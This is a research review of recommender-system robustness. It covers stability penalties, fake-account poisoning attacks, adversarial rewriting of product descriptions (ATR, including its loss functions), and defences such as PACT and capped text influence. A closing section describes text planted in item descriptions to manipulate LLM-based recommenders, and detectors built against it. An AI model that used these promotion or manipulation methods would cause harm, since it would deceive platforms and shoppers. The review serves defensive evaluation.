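### When a list ought to change

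RLS would give a perfect score to a model that ignored all new data. Next-item accuracy offers some protection against this, but these experiments include no sudden change in taste or in the catalogue between the training data and the test items.

Oh and colleagues raise the case of a new user with only a few interactions. If one interaction changes, the recommendations should change too, because each interaction is a large part of the model's data on that user. FINEST is designed to keep these lists as stable as everyone else's. A simple remedy might be to weaken the penalty for users with short histories, though this would give less protection to some of the users whose lists are least stable. Oh and colleagues leave open which other lists a platform shouldn't stabilize.

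Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2026), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose a way to measure the cost of holding on to the past. They divide a dataset into an earlier and a later period and give new identities to half of the items in the later one, so that a model has to treat them as new. They train an old model on the first period and a new model on both, then compare the two on held-out data:

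Stability = 1 − (old model's accuracy on old data − new model's accuracy on old data)

Plasticity = new model's accuracy on new data − old model's accuracy on new data

Stability here means that a model can still predict old behaviour after retraining, not that its recommendation lists stay the same. On book reviews from Goodreads, a method that recommends what similar users liked scored 1.038 for stability and 0.180 for plasticity, the ability to adapt. BPRMF, which represents users and items as lists of numbers, scored 0.989 and 0.283, and the neural network NeuMF scored 1.008 and 0.276. Across these three methods, higher stability came with lower plasticity.

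Lavoura and colleagues call these results preliminary. They tested three algorithms on one dataset, which can't establish a general trade-off, and none was a sequential recommender. But their procedure would suit FINEST well. One could save reference lists from the first period, fine-tune on both periods with and without the penalty, and measure how much the penalty reduces plasticity. Until someone does this, the finding that FINEST doesn't reduce accuracy applies only to data that resemble what the model has already seen.

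### Protecting accuracy, and proving a bound

Tan, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training*, use the idea behind CASPER to train better recommenders. They argue that early interactions affect many later training steps, so a model is trained much more thoroughly on them than on recent ones. Their method adds noise to the numbers that represent each item, with more noise for interactions that affect fewer later steps, which are mostly the recent ones.

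They then replaced items in users' histories after training and measured how much accuracy fell. On Amazon video data, replacing the first or a middle item lowered NDCG by less than 3 percent, while replacing the last one lowered it by 23.6 percent. Cascade-guided training reduced that loss. On three Amazon datasets, a SASRec model trained this way was more accurate with the last five items replaced than the ordinary model was with none replaced. Part of that lead comes from better overall accuracy, since the method also raised NDCG on the unaltered video data by 37 percent. Tan and colleagues don't measure whether the rest of the list stays the same, so their method and FINEST solve different problems.

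Other work on stability changes the training data and the model's inputs instead of adding a penalty. *Fortress* (Jagre, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal data augmentation and feature pruning (removing some of the inputs) to stabilize search recommendations.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a proof as well as measurements, because an attacker who knows a defence can look for a perturbation that nobody has tested. If a recommender would show a user N items without an attack, PORE guarantees that at least r of them remain when an attacker adds up to e fake users, whatever ratings those users give and however much the attacker knows about the system. The value of r depends on the user and on e.

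PORE trains many recommenders, each on a small random subset of the users, and recommends the items that most of them choose. With 1,000 real users and ten fake ones, a random subset of 50 has about a 60 percent chance of containing no fake users. The fake accounts can therefore influence only a limited share of the votes, and an item with a large enough lead stays recommended. Smaller subsets are less likely to include fake users but give each recommender less training data. Jia and colleagues found that without an attack, PORE was about as accurate as an ordinary recommender on MovieLens data.

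PORE's guarantee is narrower than FINEST's goal. It covers added users but not deleted or changed interactions from real users, and it sets a minimum number of items that stay in the recommendations without protecting their order. PORE also works on tables of ratings rather than ordered histories. But it gives a platform mainly worried about fake accounts a minimum that holds whatever ratings those accounts submit, whereas FINEST's figures describe only the perturbations tested in its experiments.

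## Rewriting product descriptions to raise an item's rank

The third paper, on Adversarial Text Rewriting (ATR), is about a seller who edits only the descriptions of their own products and leaves the training data unchanged. The trained recommender then rescores those products using the new text. FINEST doesn't address this attack because it stabilizes a model against changes to its training data.

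Adversarial text rewriting (ATR) targets text-aware recommenders, which turn an item's title and description into numbers and combine them with what they have learned from purchases. The text helps most with new items, which few people have bought. In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024), Oh, Verma and Kumar argue that sellers can exploit this reliance on text, and that this is more practical than creating fake users, the usual way to promote an item.

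### Promotion through fake accounts

In a poisoning attack, fake users interact with the target item and other chosen items, and the platform trains its next model on their histories. Attack studies often assume that the attacker controls accounts equal to 1 percent of the user base. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the same share of accounts for their attack, DDSP, in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*. DDSP promotes the target item while trying to keep the items users want near the top, since a visible loss of accuracy could expose the attack.

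On a platform with a million users, 1 percent means 10,000 fake accounts. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to between 500 and 1,000. Its fake users promote a second item that is easier to recommend, and they choose both items so that the model links the second to the target. On Amazon book data, with fake accounts equal to 0.1 percent of users, the target appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14 percent of real users, while the next-best attack got it there for none. With half as many fake accounts, the figure was 0.38 percent. Mao and colleagues caution that an attacker with fewer accounts must still get past registration checks and bot detection.

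Platforms can also give suspicious accounts less weight in training. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with the help of a language model, but it would not stop a seller who only edits an item's text.

Kumar had already studied generated text as an attack on a different kind of model, one that detects malicious users. In 2021, Kumar, Bing He and Mustaque Ahamad published PETGEN, which generates posts in a malicious user's own style to evade detectors that classify users by their sequence of posts, such as Facebook's TIES. PETGEN reduced the detectors' performance on data from Yelp and Wikipedia, according to Georgia Tech's *Research Finds Models Used to Detect Malicious Users on Popular Social Sites*.

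### How ATR works

The main version of ATR trains a small language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from the product descriptions in the dataset, so that it writes about books like a bookseller. In the second, it trains on two objectives at once:

L_ATR = L_text + λ · L_promotion

L_text is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which keeps the writing fluent and relevant. L_promotion rewards a higher rank:

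L_promotion = Σ_u Σ_i max( R_u − Θ(u, i) + λ₁, 0 )

Here u runs over a sample of users and i over a sample of the seller's items. Θ(u, i) is the recommender's score for item i and user u, R_u is the highest score it gives any item for that user, and λ₁ is a small margin, set to 0.01. If a user's top item scores 4.8 and the seller's item scores 4.3, the pair adds 0.51 to the loss. Oh and colleagues compare each score with R_u because simply maximising the score could keep pushing up items that are already at the top.

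During training, ATR computes this loss from the language model's internal representation of the text, not from a finished description. The recommender later processes the finished description with a different encoder, so the effect might not have carried over, but it did. With the HybridMF recommender on Amazon books, the rewritten items had an average rank of 550.5 after the first stage alone, slightly worse than the 542.5 they had with their original descriptions. The second stage alone improved the average to 398.0, and both stages together improved it to 366.0.

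A second version, ATR-ICL, prompts a larger model (Llama 2) with some of the small model's rewrites as examples. It needs no further training and produces more fluent text.

### Results on Amazon books

Oh and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of a random 1 percent of the books. The table gives the average rank of these target books and, in brackets, their share of all places in users' top-20 lists. HybridMF and AMR predict ratings or preferences without using the order of a user's past interactions, while the sequential models UniSRec and FDSA use it.

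| Recommender | Original text | ATR, white-box | ATR, black-box | ATR-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 (10.9%) | 366.0 (55.9%) | 385.0 (55.2%) | 536.1 (35.7%) |
| UniSRec | 552.1 (8.8%) | 394.8 (18.0%) | 456.5 (14.7%) | 433.0 (16.2%) |
| AMR | 549.0 (9.1%) | 497.1 (9.0%) | 529.2 (8.2%) | 526.1 (8.0%) |
| FDSA | 550.4 (9.7%) | 514.7 (13.0%) | 540.1 (10.4%) | 534.9 (10.2%) |

These ranks are hard to interpret because Oh and colleagues don't state how many books the recommenders ranked. The original ranks suggest a list of about 1,100, since randomly chosen books should be in the middle on average, although the dataset has about 10,000 books. The top-20 shares also fit a list of this length, because the roughly 100 target books would fill 9.1 percent of the places by chance if all of them were among 1,100 candidates.

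On this reading, the white-box attack on HybridMF moved the average target book from the middle of the list to the top third. Together, the targets filled about 11 of each user's top 20 places, up from two. A single target book's chance of appearing in a given user's top 20 rose from about 2 to 11 percent. This is a large effect, but a seller on the full site would compete with about ten times as many books.

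The attack had much less effect on the other models. With AMR, the average rank improved by 52 places, but the targets' share of the top 20 didn't rise, so the improvement was further down the list, where users wouldn't see it. Oh and colleagues suggest that AMR resists the attack because its training disturbs the item features, and FDSA because it relies little on text. Both explanations are plausible, but Oh and colleagues didn't test them, for example by training AMR without the disturbances.

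The experiments may also understate the danger to new products, because Oh and colleagues removed items with few interactions. A text-aware recommender relies most on the description when ranking those items.

When ATR used another small language model, POINTER, its attack on HybridMF did worse with full access to the recommender (average rank 464.7) than without it (380.7). More information shouldn't make an attacker do worse, so this result suggests caution about small differences between versions of the attack.

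A platform that monitors only accuracy would miss the attack. HybridMF's error in predicting ratings was 0.76821 without it and 0.76816 with it.

### Is it more practical than fake users?

White-box ATR is a way for a platform to test its own system, since a seller has no access to the recommender's parameters. A seller would first have to build a copy of the recommender, which ATR does with fake profiles. Oh and colleagues allow up to 5,000 fake profiles, with up to 50 interactions or queries each. Their book dataset has 28,000 users, so there could be up to 18 fake profiles for every 100 real users, compared with one per 100 for DDSP. The seller also has to know whether the recommender is sequential. If it isn't, the seller needs its prediction scores, which shops don't usually show.

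The comparison is a little unfair to ATR, because its fake profiles only have to obtain recommendations, while those used in poisoning must stay in place long enough to influence the next model. An attacker can also use one copy of the recommender for many products. But the black-box attack still needs far more fake profiles than recent poisoning attacks do, so the claim that ATR is more practical doesn't hold for this version.

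A seller could instead ask a language model for a better description. On Amazon electronics, GPT-4's rewrites improved the target items' average rank on HybridMF from 871.6 to 760.8, although GPT-4 was given no examples and knew nothing about the recommender. Black-box ATR reached 726.5, which is not much better given the extra work it takes. On books, however, GPT-4's rewrites worsened the average rank on HybridMF to 579.4, so a seller couldn't count on them.

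### Can people tell the difference?

Oh and colleagues gave five people 20 sets of descriptions each and asked them to choose the most realistic description in every set. Each set contained the original, ATR's version and one by GPT-2, an older language model. The evaluators chose ATR's version 32 times and GPT-2's nine times, which Oh and colleagues present as a preference for ATR.

If each of the 100 comparisons had one winner, the original won 59, ATR's version 32 and GPT-2's nine, so people preferred the original almost twice as often as ATR's version. ATR's descriptions were clearly more convincing than GPT-2's, but the test doesn't show that people would mistake them for real ones.

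Rewritten descriptions can be realistic but inaccurate. Some contained invented details, and ATR-ICL confused a book's author with its main character. Oh and colleagues argue that such errors matter less to an attacker, whose aim is a higher rank. The errors would probably still matter to a seller who wants to keep customers.

### Training on rewritten text

Oh and colleagues suggest training recommenders on ATR's rewrites as a defence, but they didn't build one. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, have since done something close to this for news headlines. They collect rewrites from 16 combinations of language model and method, including ATR. During training, they add a penalty for any difference between the recommender's scores for a headline and its rewrite:

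d = ( (f(h, x̃) − f(h, x)) / τ )²

Here f is the score, h the user's reading history, x the original headline, x̃ the rewrite and τ a fixed scale. The square penalizes lowering a rewritten headline's score as much as raising it, so the model doesn't learn to give all edited text lower scores.

They tested the defence by rewriting 300 headlines in a catalogue of 42,416 articles. The table shows the average number of places that ATR's rewrites gained on three news recommenders. The last column is for a version of PACT trained without any ATR rewrites.

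| Recommender | No defence | PACT | PACT without ATR rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 1,215 | 265 | 342 |
| NRMS | 1,789 | 901 | 986 |
| LSTUR | 672 | −79 | 9 |

PACT removed most of the gain on two models and about half on NRMS, and it worked almost as well against ATR without training on ATR's output. It changed NDCG by only −0.8 to +0.5 percent, although Chen and colleagues measured this on data that contained another attack's rewrites, not on clean data.

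They also retrained ATR against the defended models, and it gained slightly fewer places on NAML and NRMS than before. An attacker who trains against a defence should do better, so this may not have been a very demanding test.

The undefended results are an independent test of ATR. Its gain of 672 to 1,789 places is only 2 to 4 percent of the catalogue, much less than on HybridMF, perhaps because a headline has less text to change than a description. As with AMR, average rank is a poor measure of what people see. Simply asking a larger language model for a more engaging headline hardly changed the average rank, but it put more target articles into readers' top 50 than ATR did.

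### Limiting the influence of text

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, are less optimistic about training a recommender to resist edits. They studied new short videos, whose creators can easily change the cover and title. On an undefended model, the best edits raised a video by about 29 percentile points. Two forms of adversarial training cut this gain to about 16 points but lowered NDCG by 13 to 14 percent. AMR, which had also resisted ATR, cut the gain to 2.4 points but lowered NDCG by 36 percent. In a separate test with new keywords and fonts, AMR did no better than the undefended model.

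The strength of the attack may explain the difference from PACT's low cost. Chen and colleagues give the attacker one rewrite per headline, with instructions to preserve its meaning, while Wang and colleagues let the attacker try 200 edits per video and keep the best. In one test, a search using random words achieved 25.7 of the 32.0 points that the full attack gained, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the words meant.

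Their own defence scores a new video from its frames and lets the cover and title change that score by no more than a fixed amount, γ. With γ at 0.02, the best attack they found gained 5.4 points, and they proved that no edit to the cover or title could gain more than 7.5 on average. Recall@100 for new videos rose from 0.113 to 0.170, while NDCG for the other videos fell by 4 percent. On a second dataset, recall for new videos did not improve.

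A shop could cap the influence of descriptions in the same way, but it would need other information to judge new products. A video recommender can use a video's frames to identify what is in it, but the description may be most of the information a recommender has about a new book.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders give a language model the user's history and the available items as text and have it choose. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, found that rewriting item text did little to raise the rank of very unpopular items in these recommenders, even though text is their main input. They altered the titles of five of the least popular items in each dataset and retrained the recommender. On Goodreads books, the hit ratio for the top 50 rose from zero to at most 0.066 percent.

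Their own attack, PUDA, combines rewritten titles with fake users numbering 2 percent of the real ones. On Amazon beauty products it nearly tripled the hit ratio, but only from 0.032 to 0.093 percent. On Goodreads it did no better than inserting stray punctuation into the titles. The targeted items are the hardest to promote, and better-known ones may respond more.

Attackers can also write text aimed at the language model itself. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that add claims of popularity or hidden triggers to a description. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to detect such text, with a set of written rules that it revises after mistakes. On Amazon products, it caught 88 percent of manipulated texts and wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine ones. On Yelp businesses, the figures were 68 and 1 percent.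 A simpler filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, caught only 1 to 2 percent of manipulated texts, so fluent rewrites like ATR's would probably pass it.

Yang and colleagues tested equal numbers of manipulated and honest texts, but a real catalogue would contain far more honest ones. If 1 percent of listings were manipulated, about three quarters of the flagged listings would be honest at the Amazon error rates.

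It is also unclear which rewrites a platform should forbid. In an experiment in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a model is told to rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI shopping agents without inventing features. This is close to ordinary marketing, and a platform could more easily justify banning false claims than persuasive wording.
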